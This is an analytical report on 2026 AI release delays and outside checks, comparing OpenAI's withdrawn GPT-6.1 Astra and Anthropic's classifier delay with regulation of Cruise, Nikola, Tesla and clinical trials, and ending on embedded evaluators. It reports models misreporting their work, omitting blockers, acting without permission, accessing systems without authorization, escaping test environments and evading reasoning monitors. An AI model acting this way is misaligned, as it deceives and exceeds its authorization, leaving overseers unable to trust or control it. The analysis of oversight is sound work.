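OpenAI had aimed to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but cancelled it. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly at the time. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two related models, Sol and Luna, only a week before the cancellation.

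Researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

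Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to repair a company's website, and the agent lacks a password it needs. If it finds another way in and then reports only that the site is working again, the owner has no reason to check what it did. According to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. That persistence was also much of the reason customers would have bought the model.

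Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described both problems by comparison with the previous model, so part of the bar seems to have been that a new model shouldn't behave worse than the one it replaces. This rule is easy to apply because staff can run the same tests on both models without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable. OpenAI also had recent results to compare against. According to its change log (OpenAI, 2026), on 22 September it added a note to GPT-6 Astra's system card saying it had updated some of its alignment tests, along with that model's results on the new versions. But a company that follows only this rule can release a model that has all the faults of the last one.

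The researchers' objections clearly reached someone who could stop the release, but the Associated Press didn't name the person who made the final decision. Whether Jain could have stopped the release against the wishes of Sam Altman, the chief executive, matters more for judging how the approval process would work next time.

OpenAI withdrew its new model the day before its developer conference, where Altman was due to give the keynote. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had expected to announce a new Astra there. On the day of the conference, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the older GPT-6 Astra, to that model's system card. It could therefore offer developers something new without the withdrawn model, much as its fallback plan for GPT-4o would have allowed in 2024.

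### Fifty days to GPT-6.2 Astra

The decision was closer to a cancellation than a delay, though headlines used both words. OpenAI said it would focus on making later, more capable models safer, and on 17 November, 50 days after the withdrawal, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI didn't withdraw the whole 6.1 generation. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the price of GPT-6.2 Sol with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, which customers could already use.

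OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models in the week before the withdrawal, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Since GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, either OpenAI resumed training within weeks or it had mostly trained the model before the pause. In the second case, the pause would have delayed this launch very little.

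The evidence on whether OpenAI fixed the two faults is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own safety summary, in which GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve working as an agent. That suggests OpenAI had largely undone the increase in overstepping. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this problem.

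If an agent can't run three of the ten checks it was asked to run, and reports only that the checks went well, it has misled the user about what it didn't do. Leaving out an obstacle in this way is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1. OpenAI withdrew that model in September partly because it reported its work less honestly than its predecessor, and the model it released in November was also worse than that predecessor on a similar measure. The newer fault may well have been much milder, but readers would need scores for all three models on the same tests to judge that.

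OpenAI's summary also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, so a score that matches its predecessor's is weaker evidence than it used to be. Mowshowitz, who thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

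OpenAI relied on more than the model's good behavior, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also changed which risky requests the new models refuse, after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. Mowshowitz thought this only partly solved the problem, though he approved of how plainly OpenAI reported it.

OpenAI probably lost some sales in October and early November by skipping GPT-6.1 Astra, but few customers are likely to remember the gap. OpenAI reported that the replacement scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and the company charged 20% less per token for it.

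### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the delay would give researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

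A misuse classifier is a separate program that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A company can't fix a weak one simply by making it stricter. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at hacking, and the classifier wrongly blocks one ordinary request in 1,000. It would block about 100 harmless requests for every real attack, and a stricter setting would block even more harmless ones. To catch more attacks without annoying its customers, the company has to build a better classifier, which means collecting examples, retraining it and having people try to get past it again.

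Anthropic also delayed giving all its employees access to a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei doesn't make clear whether this was one of the models whose release he had paused. The restriction deals with a danger that a later launch date can't reduce, because models can do harm before they are on sale. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped from internal test environments, and some had broken into real systems while pursuing a goal.

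Anthropic had apparently not announced release dates for the models it held back, so outsiders can't check how late those models will be. If the six weeks started on the day of the essay, they end on 11 January 2027. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic applied a standard if it publishes the share of attacks its classifiers missed in November, the share they miss in January and the share it considers acceptable. If it reports only that it is now satisfied, they can't tell whether the classifiers improved or the company grew impatient.

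Anthropic made other changes at the same time. It is experimenting with a two-week wait before using a frontier model to help train later ones, and it has brought in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

### Earlier delays

OpenAI had already held back the Astra line once, in early August 2026, when it paused some internal work on the first Astra model after finding that it was much better than expected at cybersecurity tasks. The model might be able to find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without help, and OpenAI delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that the company also tightened restrictions on how its staff tested the model.

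OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, 26 days after the *Straits Times* story, though it was no less dangerous by then. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model to selected partners because, it said, the model could spot and exploit weaknesses in critical software. Bloomberg (2026) reported that in June the company released a different version without access to the hacking abilities. Most customers had to wait, although this was more a restricted launch than a missed date.

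| Model | Planned release | Reason for holding it back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's voice feature (2024) | Users expected it in May | OpenAI wanted more safety work | Released in the fall |
| Mythos (2026) | Unknown | Ability to attack critical software | Selected partners first, then a limited public version in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Unknown | Hacking ability | Released on 3 September with stronger protections |
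| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | October | Dishonest reports and unauthorized actions | Withdrawn, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic's new frontier models (2026) | Unknown | Weak misuse classifiers | Six-week delay, with a possible extension in January |

In most of these cases, the company kept the model and added safeguards, such as a filter, a shorter customer list or closer monitoring. OpenAI discarded GPT-6.1 Astra because the fault was in the model's own behavior. A plausible-sounding report that omits something is much harder to filter out than a user's request for an attack on a power station.

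### Why these companies could afford to wait

Both companies had a recent model to sell in the meantime. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it withdrew that model's successor. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI had used as a benchmark for its own launch less than two weeks before Amodei's essay.

Under the launch rule described earlier, a company loses less from a delay if it already sells an older model. Suppose a new model would bring in 10 units of revenue during the delay, but 8 would come from customers who would otherwise keep paying for the old one. Waiting costs the company only 2, so if the expected harm from launching is 5, it waits. A start-up with nothing else to sell would lose all 10 and would launch, even with the same test results. Uber's self-driving division was closer to the start-up's position in 2018, since it had no paying service and Uber's chief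 executive had considered closing it.

The dates were also easy to move. October was OpenAI's internal target for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company apparently hadn't told customers to expect the model then. No company in the 2026 cases delayed a model after advertising a date and booking a venue for its launch. The closest example is GPT-4o's voice feature, which OpenAI delayed while still releasing the main product on schedule.

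Each company also had a working release gate, with tests that could produce unwelcome results and someone with the authority to act on them, though neither gate is easy to inspect. The companies may have precise figures for "the bar" and "the standard", but their public explanations don't include them. Amodei has the power to stop a release, but he also has a strong reason not to, because the company he runs loses revenue when he delays a model.

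None of this guarantees a delay, since a gate depends on the tests that come before it. OpenAI had all of this in place for GPT-4o in 2024 and still launched on time because its team found nothing alarming in the week it had for testing.

Public alarm probably helped as well. The GPT-6.1 withdrawal and Anthropic's delay both followed a summer of reports about AI agents breaking out of tests and into other people's systems. After that, a company that released an agent with a known tendency to overstep would have looked reckless if the agent caused an accident. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the summer, and OpenAI held back its voice feature two years earlier, so companies can restrict or delay a release without public alarm. The effect of alarm is also hard to separate from that of the danger itself, because the models that alarmed the public were more capable than earlier ones,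 and the companies' own staff had the same reasons to worry.

### Are the delays publicity?

A cynic could point to the timing of both announcements. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 withdrawal the evening before AI executives were to meet President Trump about safety, a meeting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. Altman had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Amodei revealed Anthropic's delay in an essay that asked for new laws, and he presented the company's voluntary steps as a way of showing that it believed in them.

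*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure pushes others to copy it. Amodei openly wants other companies to notice Anthropic's practices, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which ones persuaded them. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This approach can't work if Anthropic delays a model in secret.

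A delay can be real even when the company wants credit for it. OpenAI gave up some sales, and its customers had to wait. It also told a national newspaper that its newest model deceived users, which was unflattering. Gangwar's headline was that the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have announced a new safety team instead.

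Publicity better explains which delays become known. A company benefits from saying it delayed a launch because it caught a problem, but has little to gain from saying it missed a deadline because the model was no good. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", and CyberScoop quotes him calling the recent delays "costly". Without figures for lost sales, readers can't tell how much the delays cost.

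### When a competitor doesn't wait

OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and Anthropic announced its delay 13 days later. Anthropic was therefore willing to lose some ground, which counts against the simplest version of another sceptical reading, that companies slow down only when their rivals do. However, CyberScoop took Amodei to be suggesting that Anthropic wouldn't stand alone and watch competitors pass it, and that the pause was partly meant to nudge them toward a larger halt.

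In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In the November essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. This position allows a delay of weeks to repair a classifier, but not an open-ended pause while others continue.

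In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks this is too little. Making the risk very small, he says, would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Both would let a rival's progress limit the delay, and they disagree mainly about how much time safety needs and whether a deal could provide it.

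A company can write the same condition into its safety framework by letting itself relax a requirement once a competitor has released a similar model without meeting it. There is a reasonable argument for this when the danger is misuse. If nine out of ten would-be hackers would switch to the competitor's model, holding back the company's own model prevents only a tenth of the harm. Anthropic could have made this argument about its classifiers.

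The argument fails for the faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. When an agent breaks into systems without permission, a rival's careless agent doesn't reduce the damage and, if anything, adds to it. A framework that excuses both kinds of risk because a competitor has launched would allow releases that the argument about misuse can't justify.

Even for misuse, the company that wants to launch is the one that decides whether a competitor's model is comparable and has weaker safeguards, often from a system card that leaves out the relevant tests. If two companies each have such an exception and each interprets the other's card slightly in its own favor, both can lower their requirements several times without either deciding that the original ones were wrong.

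Amodei prefers a law that applies to every developer. He would consider limiting the computing power used for AI research, but would rather block companies from training and releasing new models until they have matching safeguards. Under that rule, companies couldn't gain by skipping the safety work, and the first to finish it could launch first.

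## Which checks have worked on cars, medical devices and company claims?

Several industries already have rules like the one Amodei wants, which require a company to satisfy someone else before it goes ahead. Others rely on penalties after something goes wrong, limits on what companies may say about their products, or commitments companies make before they know their results.

A check has worked if it stopped or delayed an unsafe step, corrected a claim, or changed what the company did afterward. A company can pay a large fine and carry on as before, so a fine alone doesn't count as a success. The FDA's refusal of Neuralink's first application clearly meets this standard, since the company had to do more animal studies before it operated on anyone. Other cases are harder to judge because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the check.

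### Cruise and the crash video

Cruise, a self-driving car company controlled by General Motors, needed permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars. In the fall of 2023 it was running them in San Francisco and wanted the DMV's agreement to expand the fleet.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

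Engineers Cruise hired to find the cause concluded that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. According to Cruise, the car therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

Some early reports wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's staff met online that day with the DMV, NHTSA and other officials. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let "the video speak for itself". They told the officials about the Nissan but didn't mention the dragging.

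Cruise and the California DMV disagree about what the DMV saw. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had played the complete video several times at the meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, supported the DMV's account.

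Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish from Cruise's computers which video its staff had shown. It concluded that they had played, or tried to play, the full version, and that a bad internet connection may have frozen or blanked the part that mattered. Some DMV officials had also looked away in shock. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but it blamed Cruise's leaders for relying on the video. Its view of the company's motives deserves some caution because it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

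Another meeting that afternoon shows how much the presentation mattered. Cruise played the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical trouble. A fire official immediately asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the group watched the video up to six times. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

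Cruise had planned its meetings to show that a human driver caused the crash, and the video was good evidence of that. But the DMV had to decide whether Cruise's cars were safe, which also depended on what the car did next. Journalists learned even less, because the clip Cruise showed them stopped just before its car reached the woman.

### What the suspension changed

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order on the testing permit, the DMV justified the suspension on the grounds that the car's behavior suggested Cruise's vehicles might respond dangerously in a crash involving a pedestrian, and that the company's omission had made it harder for the DMV to assess the vehicles.

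Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had phoned the DMV's director that morning in what he called a "Hail Mary". He asked whether the DMV really wanted to suspend a permit over an accident that a human had caused. His question was fair about the first collision, but the car made the second movement on its own, and other Cruise cars ran similar software.

To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its fixes, and say why it hadn't shared complete data at the start. It stopped all driving nationwide, even with human drivers, and recalled its software in November to correct the fault. Vogt left, as did nine others, including senior legal and safety staff. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff of nearly 4,000.

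The suspension therefore took cars with a serious fault off the road and led to changes in both the software and the company. But it came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video, and it depended on a tip from another agency. The DMV had also let Cruise operate without anyone noticing the fault. Withdrawing permission after an injury protects people less than finding the problem beforehand, as the FDA did with some of Neuralink's problems.

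Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, far less than it must have cost the company to ground its fleet. Cruise agreed to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false record and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

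The criminal case concerned Cruise's written reports. NHTSA required a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but the reports Cruise filed one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, so the agency had the facts even though the reports were wrong. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gives these details in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, Cruise had to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms within three years.

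NHTSA's settlement also led Cruise to review its earlier crash reports and amend four of them to add details about what its automated driving system had done. Those reports would probably have stayed incomplete if a Cruise car had not dragged someone in San Francisco.

### A truck that rolled downhill

In 2018, Nikola, an American start-up developing electric and hydrogen trucks, released a video in which one of its semi-trucks appeared to be driving along a road. The team had towed the prototype to the top of a hill and filmed it rolling down, according to Transport Topics' *Nikola Founder Trevor Milton Receives Full Pardon From Trump*. Hindenburg Research, an investment firm betting that Nikola's share price would fall, exposed the staging in September 2020 by publishing its evidence.

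In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about its products, technology and commercial prospects, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021). A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of securities and wire fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023.

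President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025. Two weeks earlier, prosecutors had asked for nearly $700 million in restitution for shareholders, which Milton no longer had to pay, according to Axios' *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to a Trump re-election fund less than a month before the 2024 election. The donation doesn't prove that he bought the pardon, but other founders may conclude that a conviction isn't always final.

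The case corrected Nikola's claim only after investors who believed it had bought shares. It is harder to say how much the case discouraged other companies. Suppose a misleading film would bring in 50 units of investment and the penalty is 125. A founder who cares only about money will be deterred only if the chance of paying it is above 40%. Weak evidence, a cheap settlement or a pardon can lower that chance, as can a long delay, because a start-up may run out of money before anyone collects.

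The law used against Nikola protects investors. It can cover a safety claim that a company uses to raise money, so it might apply if Gruendel could prove that Figure AI misled investors about its safety plan. It offers much less to a pedestrian or factory worker, who may be hurt by a machine without having bought shares in its maker.

### California's case over "Autopilot"

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016. The California DMV's false-advertising case covered marketing from May 2021 onward. The DMV objected to both names and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

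Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also said the case violated its right to free speech. The first argument shows that when enforcement is slow, a company can use the regulator's delay in its defense.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found Tesla's marketing misleading. The judge proposed suspending the company's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings that December but reduced the penalty, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer license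 suspended.

Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and neither suspension took effect, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). So the check corrected a claim, four years and nine months after the disputed wording first appeared. Once Tesla faced a month without selling cars in the state, the correction took about two months. The DMV hasn't shown that drivers now pay more attention, and people who bought their cars under the old names may still believe what those names suggested.

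Tesla is still contesting the ruling in court. It sued on 13 February 2026, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Electrek wondered why Tesla was fighting a decision it had already obeyed. One possible reason is that an official finding of false advertising could help customers seeking refunds.

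In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Few people will pay a lawyer to recover the price of one software package, so without a class action a company may never have to answer for small losses to many customers.

Tesla renamed its FSD system in Europe while still seeking approval there. By October 2026 it was calling the system Tesla Assisted Driving, after regulators questioned whether the old name overstated what it could do (IBTimes UK, *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe*, 2026). Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, sees the new name as a bid for the votes needed to approve the system throughout the EU. Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading".

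Musk had warned that delaying European approval would lead to deaths. If the software prevents crashes, he has a point, and every approval system has this drawback. But Tesla could give the software a more accurate name without delaying its release.

### Britain's rules on words

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets the government authorize a vehicle as self-driving, and Part 4 creates two offences for businesses that market other vehicles as if they had that status.

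Section 78 reserves certain terms for authorized vehicles. The government chose eight in July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026): "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle, so a company can still advertise automated windshield wipers.

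Section 79 is broader, covering any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorized vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally" on British roads. A film could break it without using any of the eight terms. Ministers left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" off the list and expect to handle them under Section 79, according to Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*.

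The most useful provision is a sentence in section 79 that requires courts to assume an unauthorized vehicle can't drive itself. Prosecutors therefore don't have to test the car, and a company can't defend its advertisement by arguing that the car is better than the authorities think. The company has to get authorization before it claims that the car can drive itself.

Either offence carries a maximum of two years in prison, and fines are unlimited. Directors and managers are also liable if they agreed to the offence or it happened through their neglect. A business can commit the offence from anywhere in the world if it should expect its marketing to reach people who drive in Great Britain. It has a defence to the confusion offence if it took all reasonable precautions.

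Neither offence is in force yet. Ministers signed the regulations on 1 July 2026 and put them before Parliament six days later, and both offences are due to take effect on 7 January 2027, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026). The only visible effect so far is that firms such as Morgan Lewis are advising companies to review their advertisements. Britain's competition authority can already act against false advertising under a general consumer law and impose penalties of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

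If Tesla released its 2016 video to British drivers after that date, the caption saying that the car was driving itself would very probably break the law. So would the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", because it contains one of the eight terms. Nikola's film would fall outside these rules because it misled people about the truck's engine, not about who was driving. The rules protect road users, so a company could still make the same claim in a private pitch to investors.

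### Committing before the results

Medical researchers prevent some inflated claims by publicly registering a trial before it starts and naming the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. Without that commitment, they could measure many things and present whichever one improved. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one. Filming ten takes of a demonstration and publishing only the best one has the same effect.

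In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined whether trial results changed after registration became compulsory. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

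That difference is much too large to be luck. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which suggests how registration might have caused the difference. Before registration, researchers could have presented that other measure as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much the same as in the earlier period.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed too. Ordinary treatment for heart disease got better, which left less for a new drug to improve. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first, and journals tightened their reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the drop. But all the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so comparing trials within either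 period couldn't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. It is still reasonable to think that registration corrected some claims, but it is much less clear how many.

In October 2020 Waymo published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which explains how it decides whether its cars are ready to drive without a human. The document came out about three weeks after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public, so people there couldn't read it before the launch. It came out before the company's driverless services in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo later described its approach to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

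Readers can use these documents to judge whether Waymo considered the right dangers. The documents are less binding than a registered trial because they mostly describe methods and don't include a full set of public pass marks. If a company announced that it would open in a new city only after five million miles with no more than two serious collisions, outsiders could tell that it had broken its word if it had three and opened anyway. They couldn't tell if the company had promised only to review its collision data carefully, because it could then open after two collisions or ten.

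Waymo also writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those criteria have ever stopped a release, since they would normally never see a version that failed.

### Speed, cost and tip-offs

| Check | How quickly it acted | What it cost | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing permission (Cruise) | 22 days after the crash | Cruise lost its driverless service and much of its staff | An injury, then a tip from another agency |
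| Prosecution and settlement (Nikola) | Nearly four years from the video to the settlement | $125 million for the company, and a long trial | A firm betting against the shares |
| Case over marketing (Tesla in California) | Four years and nine months | A change of wording for Tesla, and years of work for the DMV | Anyone could read the website |
| Rules on words (Britain) | Not in force until January 2027 | Little for a company that obeys | Anyone can read the advertisements |
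| Registering a trial | Before the results | Little to register, but researchers may have to report a failure | Anyone can compare the plan with the published result |

Requiring permission was the quickest check because the DMV only had to find an unreasonable risk, not prove a crime, before it acted. Cruise could argue afterward. This check also does the most harm when a regulator is wrong, because it keeps a good product off the market and the people it would have helped rarely know. A badly worded advertising rule does less harm, since it mostly just makes a company find another phrase.

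Rules on wording and registration depend least on accidents and whistleblowers because the evidence is public from the start, but they also cover the fewest problems. Britain's rules can stop a company from calling a car self-driving, but not from selling a driver-assistance system that brakes too late. Outsiders usually learn about that kind of fault only when an insider reports it or someone gets hurt. Miller's warning reached Uber executives five days before the crash in Tempe, but it didn't go to anyone outside the company who could have stopped the cars.

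A regulator's power to refuse is therefore only as good as its information, much of which comes from the company. Penalties are probably best used against companies that withhold that information. Cruise's $500,000 fine was trivial compared with its other losses, but it came with a criminal charge for omitting from a report that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. When prosecutors agreed to settle, they also gave Cruise credit for making sure that the employees identified as responsible no longer worked there.

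## Which outside checks on AI releases have worked so far?

California's DMV could order Cruise's cars off the road because the company needed permits to run them. American AI developers generally don't need a permit to release a model, and most outsiders who examine a model before release do so at the developer's invitation. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and began bringing in embedded evaluators.

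### Why test before the final checkpoint?

Outside testers have often received a model's final checkpoint shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Testing comes too late if the model has already done serious damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff react to a warning, which testing the model alone can't show. Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, so testers need other evidence, such as records of what it did when staff used it for real work.

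Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4, and METR spent its 15 days with o3 testing such checkpoints. But an early checkpoint doesn't help much if it arrives two weeks before launch, since the company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

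METR's work on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how little a quick test can settle. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Someone inside Anthropic could have looked at what its researchers were getting the model to do.

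Developers know their own training runs better than outside evaluators do. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, takes a different skill from building models. An outside group can pool what it learns about scheming across companies, but only if several of them give it access. It can also read confidential material and publish only its conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so it matters who chose the evaluator and how much it saw.

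### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four participating groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The nonprofit research lab Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

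| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks), then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
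| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Apollo's and METR's questions are the ones a test of the final model can't answer. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

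OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the program. By then, Transluce hadn't started work and Apollo had only just announced its pilot, so the program can hardly have affected that release.

None of the published terms appears to give an assessor the power to stop a launch. Transluce's arrangement comes closest, since it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also raise disputes about access with the committee. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. An assessor could therefore report an alarming result to people with the authority to delay a launch, if it finishes in time.

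### What the assessors can say, and whom they can ask

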